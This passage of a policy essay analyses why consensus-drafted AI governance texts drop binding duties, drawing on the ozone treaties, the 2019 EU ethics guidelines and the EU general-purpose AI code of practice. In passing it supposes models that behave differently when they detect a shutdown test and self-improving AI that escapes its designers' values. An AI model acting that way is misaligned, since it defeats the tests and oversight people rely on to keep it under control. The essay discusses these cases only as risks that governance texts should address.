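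Later statements support parts of the argument and complicate others. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other groups protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made rights risks optional while keeping loss of control mandatory, which was the displacement they had feared. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Amnesty International complained that voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable regulation, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). However, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian rights group, blamed technological ambition and geopolitical positioning, not fear of catastrophe, for crowding out accountability at the summit, so enforceable rights duties can evidently be left out even when extreme risks are not the reason.

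Some campaigners have since stopped treating the two concerns as rivals. In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future called for strict regulation of both existing and future harms in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. The American trade union federation AFL-CIO had signed the 2023 letter, and in March 2026 its Tech Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which all campaign on extreme risks.

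A related charge is "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look restrained without accepting any real restraint. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term in 2019 to the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped write in an expert group where nearly half the members represented business. In excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he describes ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. The complaint is that soft text replaces binding rules on any subject, so it does not depend on one risk displacing another. Metzinger criticized the guidelines for ignoring long-term risks. He also called them the best in the world, which suggests that a text can be partly decorative and still be better than none.

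### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that a sentence will stay in the text if it only names a catastrophe, but they make different predictions about sentences that impose duties. The table applies them to four invented clauses in a text that large AI developers help to write.

| Invented clause | If the least willing party sets the content | If powerful developers remove what binds them |
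|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI may threaten human survival." | Stays | Stays |
| "Developers shall not release a model that fails a shutdown test." | Goes if the parties disagree enough about the risk | Goes |
| "Developers shall pay for outside audits of hiring software." | Stays if every party thinks the harm justifies the cost | Goes |
| "Schools shall report failures of AI software." | Stays if every party thinks the harm justifies the cost | Stays, because schools have no seat |

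The audit clause is the most useful test. If developers succeed in removing it even though everybody accepts that biased hiring software does harm, disagreement about the risk cannot be the reason. The two explanations also differ over who removes a clause. It may be a party that honestly doubts the danger, as in the first explanation, or the party that would have to pay for the clause or obey it, as in the second. That second party may succeed even without a formal veto.

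Power and the consensus rule lead to the same result when the most powerful participant is also the least willing, as a country with leading AI developers might be in talks on limiting advanced models. Its veto would then be weak evidence for either explanation. Comparing reluctant parties of different sizes gives better evidence. If drafters override small countries and minor companies but give way to large ones, power explains more of the outcome than the consensus rule does.

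The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the kind of agreement we would expect if the second explanation were right. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the accord's commitments as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The form of the accord alone does not show that the companies removed anything. To show that, we would need an earlier version that contained a binding duty, or a proposal for one that was refused.

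### Companies that ask for rules and deletions by outsiders

Companies do sometimes ask for limits on themselves. In September 2026, as Fight for the Future noted, the heads of major AI companies called for a "pause" on development. A developer might sincerely want a limit that applies to everyone, because it would lose customers to rivals if it adopted the limit alone. It might also favor a rule that it already meets and its competitors do not. Either motive counts against the claim that influential companies oppose every duty. Still, a company gives up little by making a public appeal. It would be much stronger evidence if a company defended a specific risk threshold, with outside enforcement, while other participants were trying to cut it from a draft.

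Concern about extreme risks also comes from people who have no AI product to sell. Before the Bletchley summit, the non-profit Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* that no company had developed the shared safety protocols it considered necessary, and it wanted governments to step in. Because the institute was asking for duties on developers, it is hard to see its interest in extreme risks as a service to them. The rights groups can reply that developers might welcome discussion of extreme risks while resisting the duties.

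Some deletions come from people with no commercial stake. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, seems to have disbelieved in catastrophic risks rather than feared the cost of addressing them. Independent chairs, not companies, made the rights risks optional in the EU's draft code. The groups that protested feared that the chairs were under pressure "to gain maximum sign up". This would be a case of anticipated reactions, in which the companies got their way without having to ask. That may be true, but the same explanation could fit any deletion by a neutral drafter, so no drafting history could contradict it. To show that power caused a deletion, critics need more specific evidence, such as a company's threat to withdraw or a chair's account of which refusals the drafters were trying to avoid.

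## The view that disputed items are better left out

Defenders of consensus drafting often think a text is better without a disputed clause, whereas both explanations so far treat the missing clause as a loss. These defenders argue that people who disagree deeply can act together if they keep the disagreement out of the document, and that some questions should wait for better evidence or for a body with the authority to answer them.

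### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the theory for this view in a series of Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), where he asked how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. His answer was the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they care about stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein argued that judges constantly work this way because they have many cases, little time and colleagues they must keep working with. Leaving out the deep reasons also shows respect, since judges don't have to attack each other's basic commitments when they can decide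 the case without doing so.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) recommends leaving out the theory behind a decision but keeping the decision, which can be as specific as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. According to Sunstein, when judges disagree about an abstraction, they "move to a level of greater particularity". His argument therefore doesn't support replacing a shutdown test with a promise of "responsible" AI, which makes the standard more abstract.

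Sunstein recognized that people also agree on abstractions while disagreeing about what they require in particular cases. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators have created whole regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving other people to decide what those terms mean. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, called such agreements crucial to making constitutions. But a constitution usually comes with courts that must eventually decide what its abstractions require, and there is no such court for a summit declaration on AI.

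### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI researchers and advocates, some of whom worry about present harms such as biased algorithms while others worry about much more capable future systems. They feared that if the two camps quarreled in public, policymakers would treat both as interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, since a 2003 dispute between the researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the field. They found a more encouraging example in the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, who kept to concrete policy goals they agreed on and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

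Stix and Maas thought an incompletely theorized agreement made sense when a disagreement looked intractable for now and the practical problem was urgent. They suggested four areas where both camps could want the same policy:

- Norms for AI researchers on work that others could misuse. One camp fears crime and disinformation, the other the open development of advanced AI.
- International regulation of military AI, on which people from both camps had already worked together.
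- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation.
- Limits on using AI to steer what people see and think. This is a privacy and manipulation problem today, and some people also fear that a future generation could use such tools to fix its values in place permanently.

The list includes military AI, which is a high-stakes subject, but nothing on it limits the building or release of the most advanced models. This follows naturally from the method, which selects what both camps want. Stix and Maas accept that some projects will matter to only one camp. If only one camp takes loss of control seriously, even a well-made agreement of this kind could leave that risk out.

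They acknowledged that such an agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits and a new question can suddenly break it. They called it a stopgap and warned that adopting one too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy. They also conceded that their proposal assumes AI problems are urgent, which other people dispute.

Stix and Maas admitted that a vague text may only look like an agreement. Of their admissions, this is the most damaging for anyone who wants to use the idea to defend AI declarations. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be a real agreement on policy, but a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" might not be. They called that outcome a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it produces no clear action and makes the underlying disagreement harder to discuss openly.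 Their remedy was to tie every agreement to a concrete policy, so a text that drops its concrete policies and keeps its principles does not meet their condition.

### A standard should record settled practice

Standards bodies give a different reason for leaving disputed items out. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Suppose a committee decides that a model passes a shutdown test if it stops when a tester tells it to, and researchers then discover that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A certificate based on that test is now weak evidence of safety, but companies can keep displaying it until the committee revises the standard, and any law that refers to the standard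 has the same flaw.

NIST therefore sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. It lists terminology and methods of testing for bias as ready. Measuring the energy that AI models use needs more scientific work first, and techniques for explaining a model's outputs need basic research. Some topics are only partly ready. NIST wants further study of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and of which tests work best for safety risks. It also thinks organizations need more groundwork on how to set their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept.

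A committee that followed this plan would probably standardize bias tests well before a limit on dangerous models, even if nobody vetoed the limit. Practices for handling new dangers are less settled than those for old ones, so a rule that treats every subject alike can still leave out some of the most serious dangers. NIST did ask for accelerated study of the topics that weren't ready, which is better than ignoring them.

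Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, told NIST that it agreed with putting the science first. Companies that a strict standard would bind have an interest in waiting, so their support isn't much evidence either way, though the argument may still be right.

### Value choices and who should make them

Better science would not settle every disputed clause. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their test case. Members of standards committees have to put their disagreements in technical terms, and many interviewees doubted that the committees could handle questions of value. One example was the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection process may be discriminatory if a protected group's success rate is below 80 percent of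 the most favored group's. If an employer accepts half of its male applicants, it should accept at least 40 percent of the women. An interviewee pointed out that a company following a standard built on this rule would break British equality law.

Researchers can improve how a company measures its selection rates, but no experiment will show that 80 percent is the right cutoff. A risk threshold for advanced AI also depends on both measurement and judgment. Research may show how much a model would help somebody build a weapon, but people would still have to decide how much help is too much, so waiting for the science won't be enough to write the clause.

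The other half arguably belongs to legislatures. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that civil society groups, smaller companies and poorer countries had too little presence on the committees. One contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Such a committee has a weak claim to decide what dangers the public should bear. NIST suggests that drafters look for common ground on values in agreements that governments have already made, such as human rights treaties. Rights groups that distrust corporate influence could accept much of this argument, provided that a legislature actually decides.

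### The ozone precedent

Diplomats can also argue that a limited agreement signed by every major power is worth having because they can add to it later. The classic example involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

By January 1985 negotiators had two rival plans for controlling CFCs, according to the *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) from the UN Environment Programme, which ran the talks. Canada, speaking for six countries, proposed four roughly equivalent options from which each state could choose. This plan concentrated on spray cans, which had cheaper substitutes. The European Economic Community wanted to cap production capacity. The American expert objected that the cap was so far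 above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The Community's expert replied that the other plan was little more than a short-term ban on CFCs in spray cans. An observer from the European chemical industry presented calculations in which the threat was distant even if CFC use grew significantly.

Commercial interest and honest doubt are hard to separate here, because each side was proposing, at least in part, what it had done at home. The Community already had a capacity cap, and the American expert praised the rival plan for rewarding governments that had already cut CFC use.

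The experts sent both plans to the Vienna conference, which in March adopted a convention containing neither. The convention's parties promised "appropriate measures" and joint research. But the final act, published in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), also includes a resolution on the missing controls. In it, the conference noted that the experts had not finished their protocol on CFCs, asked UNEP's director to convene a group to continue the work, and authorized a conference to adopt the result "if possible in 1987".

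Governments met that date by adopting the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It contained the binding reductions that, as the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains, they had been unable to agree on in Vienna. The convention that omitted those reductions entered into force a year after the protocol was adopted, on 22 September 1988, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990). Governments then amended the protocol four times between 1990 and 1999 and again in 2016, and every UN member has ratified both treaties.

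Patience was only one of the causes. LegaCarta's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists a ten-year grace period for developing countries, a fund to help them adopt new technology, and restrictions on trade in the controlled substances. Negotiators use different duties, side payments and pressure like these to overcome a party's reluctance in any case. British scientists also provided new evidence in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, when they reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

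According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018), the ozone treaties are widely regarded as among the most successful environmental agreements in history, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Climate negotiators used the same two-step design, and the United States repudiated the second step, the Kyoto Protocol. The ozone case shows that a thin first text can lead to a strong second one, but not how often it does.

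### A second venue and enough time

The Vienna conference left out the controls but said who would work on them and when governments might meet to adopt them. The convention let each state adopt stricter rules at home, so the weak text did not prevent states from acting in the meantime. When an AI text drops a clause without any such arrangement, readers cannot tell whether the clause was prudently postponed or vetoed.

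Other bodies could take up what AI standards omit. Roberts and Ziosi would have the traditional standards bodies handle well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to faster organizations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. They found that links between the standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak. The faster organizations also work more closely with AI companies, so companies may end up shaping the clauses that were meant to bind them. Company control is greatest in developers' own safety frameworks, which *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares with international risk management standards. A developer can include a limit in its framework that no committee would agree to, but can also rewrite it later.

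Fort also suggests setting safety thresholds among the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the European Union), whose attitudes to risk are fairly similar. Fort rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. China is not a signatory, so a threshold agreed by the group would not bind Chinese developers.

Legislatures have sometimes settled the disputed questions. Some of the red lines missing from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines later became prohibitions in its AI Act. But the Act leaves many details to European standards bodies, whose standards are behind schedule. A hard choice will go unmade if legislators consider it technical and leave it to the engineers, who consider it political and hand it back.

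The condition on time is harder to meet. Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. The usual wait for a revision is then five years, whereas the ozone controls returned after 30 months. A committee that started work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the full 36 months would usually begin its first revision in November 2030. It could start sooner, but the members who had kept a clause out would have a say in that decision.

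Rapid change is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a standard that committees revise slowly. It doesn't justify waiting for practice to settle, because with the newest systems that may never happen. Drafters can often include a duty without specifying how to measure compliance. They could require every developer to publish a limit and let an outside body check that the developer keeps to it, while leaving the measurement method to a document that experts update every few months. If drafters leave out the duty as well as the method, the state of the science explains only part of the omission.

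How long drafters can safely wait also depends on whether people could repair the harm. In 1985 the American expert argued that scientific uncertainty about ozone would probably last for several years, and that past a critical point the loss might be rapid and beyond short-term repair. Postponing a rule on biased hiring software harms the people the software rejects, but legislators can still correct the rule afterward. If people lost control of a sufficiently capable AI system, they might have no chance to adopt the missing clause later.

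### Where the three views part

The three explanations give different answers on five points.

| Point in dispute | The least willing party sets the content | Powerful participants remove what binds them | Drafters set unsettled matters aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who removes items? | Any party whose consent the others need, large or small | Influential parties that would have to pay or obey | Drafters and experts, including those with nothing to lose |
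| Which risks go? | Severe risks whose probability the parties dispute | Any risk, grave or mild, that is costly for those parties to control | Risks without accepted tests or shared values |
| Does the subject go, or the commitment? | The costly commitment goes and the subject stays | The commitment goes, and the subject too if those parties control the agenda | The unready measure goes, and the subject stays as a matter for further work |
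| Is the consensus rule the cause? | Yes, and majority voting would save many items | Only partly, since the same parties would have influence under other rules | No, since a careful majority would leave out the same items |
| Do removed items return elsewhere? | Only if others outvote, pay or exclude the reluctant party | Only where those parties have less influence | Yes, once the evidence is in or a suitable body takes them up |

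The last point takes years to check. An item drafters dropped in 2019 has had seven years to appear in another text, while one they dropped in November 2026 has had only a few weeks.

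## The EU ethics guidelines of 2019: who removed the red lines and the long-term risks

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI. Some members strongly wanted the guidelines to include a list of AI uses that Europe should rule out altogether and a passage on the dangers of much more capable systems, but both were dropped during drafting. Different people seem to have been behind the two removals, and enough time has passed to see what was later restored.

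### Fifty-two members and nine months

The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set up the group in June 2018. Only four of its 52 members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26, exactly half, with the trade associations included. In slides published by the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called the guidelines ethics washing, counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. These add up to 52, so he presumably counted the trade associations as civil society.

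Ursula Pachl, the member from the European consumer organization BEUC, complained to Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three seats. They belonged to SAP's own AI expert, the technology trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she explains that the rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. The members approved the document as a whole, with a note on its first page that they did not all agree with every statement. Smuha argues that consensus prevented any one interest group from imposing its views. That is a fair point about adding clauses, but far fewer than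 26 people can keep a clause out.

The group had six months to write a first draft and three more to finish, while also preparing separate recommendations on policy and investment. Members criticized the timetable.

### The red lines went before the public saw a draft

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had originally asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

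A leaked early draft contained a list of "Red Lines" that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops. The group had renamed the list "Critical concerns raised by AI" by the time it published a draft for consultation on 18 December 2018. In that draft, AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the members admitted that they had not agreed on how much of a concern each area was.

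The most important change therefore came before the consultation, which drew more than 500 comments according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Those comments cannot have caused it, and anyone who compared only the two published versions would miss it. The published versions also differ, but not always in the direction critics suggest.

| Subject | Public draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
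|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Government should "never" score citizens systematically. A separate passage on large-scale moral scoring treats it as a concern. | No "never". Scoring needs a clear justification, and the concern now covers private bodies too. |
| Identification by face or other biometric data | A strong concern where existing law or core values do not clearly warrant it. | Still a concern. Existing law must clearly warrant the use. |
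| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. | Almost the same. |
| Autonomous weapons | A risk of an uncontrollable arms race, with a remark that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. | The same arms-race warning, without the remark. |
| Long-term risks | A subsection with three named examples, each explained in a note. | A short paragraph, with the examples in a footnote. |

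The group most clearly weakened the text on citizen scoring. The draft's section on citizens' rights prohibited systematic scoring by government outright. The group replaced this with a general statement that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these should be safeguarded. The separate passage on scoring became somewhat stricter, but it requires a justification, which implies that some scoring can be justified. The passage on autonomous weapons, however, became slightly firmer. In both versions the group supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on such weapons.

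The group also moved the concerns to the back of the document in the April version, next to examples of the good that AI could do. They had been in the first chapter in December, alongside the ethical principles.

The group also dropped milder items. The draft had five ethical principles, and the final text has four, because the group removed "beneficence", the principle that AI should do good. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points. The concerns, by contrast, all kept at least a paragraph. This is some evidence that consensus doesn't remove only the gravest matters, although dropping a general wish to do good probably harms the public less than dropping a ban.

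In a new section on trade-offs, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that developers should not proceed with a system in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that such situations can arise. He therefore overstated the change when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. Sunstein advised people who disagree about abstractions to settle particular cases, but the experts did the reverse. They agreed that limits exist and did not name any application that would fail the test.

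### Who objected to the red lines

The claim that industry removed the red lines rests on testimony from Metzinger and Pachl. Metzinger said that many industry representatives pushed to have the term "red lines" erased from the whole document. Pachl said that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, were keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger's slides and newspaper article contain similar complaints, but they come from the same witness.

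Both witnesses had wanted a stricter document, so they had reason to blame their opponents. But both were in the room, their accounts agree, and Pachl named a particular person, who had a chance to deny the claim. The witnesses are probably right that industry members led the push, but less is known about why. Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the red lines, so the industry members evidently did not all agree.

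A likely reason companies fought over voluntary guidelines is that the group writing them was about to advise the Commission on legislation. If its members had declared in April that facial identification should not happen in Europe, they would have found it awkward to leave a ban out of their legal recommendations in June. Klöver and Fanta add that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and that this pause suited DigitalEurope and its member companies.

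The only reason members gave against the red lines in the December draft was that they disagreed about how serious the concerns were. Some may also have believed a more respectable argument, that a group of unelected experts should not decide what Europe forbids.

### Two academics and the footnote on long-term risks

In the December draft, the group named three long-term concerns:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have subjective experiences;
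- artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them;
- artificial general intelligence (AGI) that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

The third is a version of loss of control. The group explained in a note that such a system might stop following human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of improvement. The group wrote that research in this area should meet safety conditions. It accepted that these scenarios might be very improbable, but argued that the potential harm was great enough to justify spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

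This part was so disputed that the group added a separate warning calling it "highly controversial" among the members. In the final text, the group kept a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of possible long-term concerns. It moved the three examples to a footnote, added superintelligence to them, and wrote that many people consider such things unrealistic. It cut both the explanation of how AI might escape its designers' intentions and the safety conditions for research. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", which slightly overstates the change.

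Klöver and Fanta also reported that two academic members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns remained. They did not say who told them this or quote either academic. Metzinger, who had argued for the passage, was one of their main interviewees, so the claim may come from his side of the dispute. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls working with Metzinger late in the process on material that did not reach the final version, but does not say who rejected it.

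Smuha's account shows that the dispute was real whether or not anyone threatened to leave, so the threat matters less as evidence. The members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were among those risks. Smuha also reports that divisions on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow interest groups. The public comments were just as divided.

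The group had taken its five draft principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper Floridi and Dignum had both helped write. If the threat did happen, it probably would have worked because the group would otherwise have had to publish an ethical framework without two of the people who had developed it. In Underdal's terms they were pivotal, even though they had no company behind them and no formal veto. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on an ethics board, but they offer no evidence that this affected his view of AGI.

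Commercial interest therefore plausibly explains why the red lines were removed, but it doesn't explain well why the long-term risks were. Those seem more likely to have been dropped because scholars who judged the scenarios unrealistic objected strongly enough that the other side gave way.

This case also shows a weakness in the assumption that skeptics will refuse burdensome measures but accept sentences that merely name a risk. The December passage would have required almost nothing of anyone, yet some members objected to naming the risk at all, perhaps because they thought that discussing conscious machines would make the whole document look foolish. Even mentioning a risk has a drawback when it sounds like science fiction to some of the drafters.

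In the December draft, the group stated that every AI system at the time was built for a particular task, and it put a low probability on the scenarios in the near future. The skeptics could point to how narrow the systems were, but that was a reason for the low probability rather than for removing the scenarios. Even the argument for leaving out unsettled matters favored keeping the proposal to fund research, since research might settle them.

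### What came back in the AI Act

The same experts reversed part of their decision within three months. In their policy recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, they called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns, Smuha reports. They also recommended banning the use of AI for citizen scoring and limiting mass surveillance, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring*. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations, so a committee on which DigitalEurope had a leading role could evidently still agree to a ban. Fanny Hidvegi, a member from the digital rights group Access Now, still found the document unclear about red lines and enforcement.

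One explanation consistent with what happened is that members who were unwilling to forbid something themselves were willing to ask legislators to do it. Another is that a ban on citizen scoring mainly restricts governments, so companies had little to lose.

The European Commission describes the group's work as central to its later approach to AI. That approach led to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which lists prohibited practices in Article 5. In a consultation document published by the Dutch senate, the Commission says these practices pose unacceptable risks to fundamental rights and European values. The four red lines that Metzinger described fared very differently from one another in the Act.

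Of the deleted red lines, the one on citizen scoring came back most fully. Article 5 prohibits public bodies and companies from scoring people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. A bank can still assess whether a customer is likely to repay a loan. The sentence deleted from the December draft did not cover private companies, but it said "never", without these conditions.

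The red line on facial identification came back in a much narrower form. The Act forbids the police to identify people remotely in public places in real time, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Identifying people afterward from recorded footage is not on the prohibited list, though other rules apply. Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

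The concern about covert AI became a duty of disclosure in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Systems authorized by law to detect or investigate crime are exempt.

The AI Act did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons. Legislators excluded AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes from the Act, so Article 5 does not apply to such weapons or to research on them.

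Defenders of the 2019 guidelines could say that this history vindicates them. The experts left out bans they could not agree on, and an elected parliament and national governments later wrote versions with workable exceptions. The lines were hard to draw. After the Act had become law, respondents to a Commission consultation were still asking for clearer guidance on social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, according to Diritto Bancario's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025). A one-line prohibition written in 2018 would have raised the same questions.

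But the legislators adopted the prohibitions before those questions were answered, and left the Commission to explain the details in guidelines. The experts could likewise have published their red lines and recorded which members objected, since their rules allowed dissenting opinions. The argument for waiting also fails for autonomous weapons, because the legislators excluded that subject.

Article 5 also does not prohibit AI systems that improve themselves without supervision or that people cannot shut down. Loss of control returned to EU policy in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which treats it as a risk for developers to manage.

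## The EU code of practice: extreme risks kept, rights made optional

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission between October 2024 and July 2025, releasing three drafts along the way. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to assess four risks, including loss of control, before they put their most advanced models on the market. The first draft required them to assess six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The drafters later made assessing discrimination optional but kept loss of control as a required risk. Critics of consensus drafting would predict roughly the opposite.

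### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The code describes one way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organization. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

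A company that refuses to sign still has these duties under binding law. It must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission will decide whether its approach is good enough. Refusing therefore gains a company less than it did in the invented talks on a safety test, where failure to agree left everybody with no rule at all. Signing does not guarantee that the regulator will find a company compliant, since the chairs wrote in every draft that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

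The chairs described the code as a possible bridge until European standards bodies adopt harmonised standards for these models.

### Who held the pen

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of these models, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs. Its criteria included expertise and the absence of financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had publicly warned about loss of control, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the interview study of AI standards experts, was a vice-chair. Nine of the 13 were responsible for the safety and security chapter.

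About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and the chairs decided what to change.

From the first round, developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups could join the working groups and send comments. In March 2025, with one round left, the chairs planned to invite them to additional workshops.

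The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is an unusually good source on how the code was drafted, because after most of the safety commitments the chairs explained what they had changed and often which side had asked for it.

### From six required risks to four

In the table, "required" means that every signatory must treat the risk as systemic and assess it.

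| Risk | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyberattack | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
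| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | An example under loss of human oversight | No entry of its own | A possible source of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional list | Developers must consider it but may set it aside |
| Privacy violations | Developers may add it | Developers must consider adding it | Optional list | Developers must consider it but may set it aside |

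The six entries come from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a convenient guide to the third draft. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based it mainly on that draft and wrote it as a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The framework covers the risks of cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

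Critics said that the third draft made rights optional. That was true of discrimination, but privacy violations and surveillance had never been on the required list. In November the chairs let developers decide whether to add them, and asked participants what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children. In December they put all of these on a list that developers had to consider.

The chairs partly reversed the demotion in the final text, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A developer must now list the risks its model might pose, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights. The examples it must draw on include discrimination and privacy. It then keeps only the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer can therefore examine discrimination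 and conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk. It cannot exclude the four required risks in this way, and it must also define measurable levels of danger for them.

One rights duty, reporting violations, grew stronger during drafting. In the second draft, the chairs told developers to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property. They left out violations of fundamental rights, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes them. Under the final text, a developer must report such a violation within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

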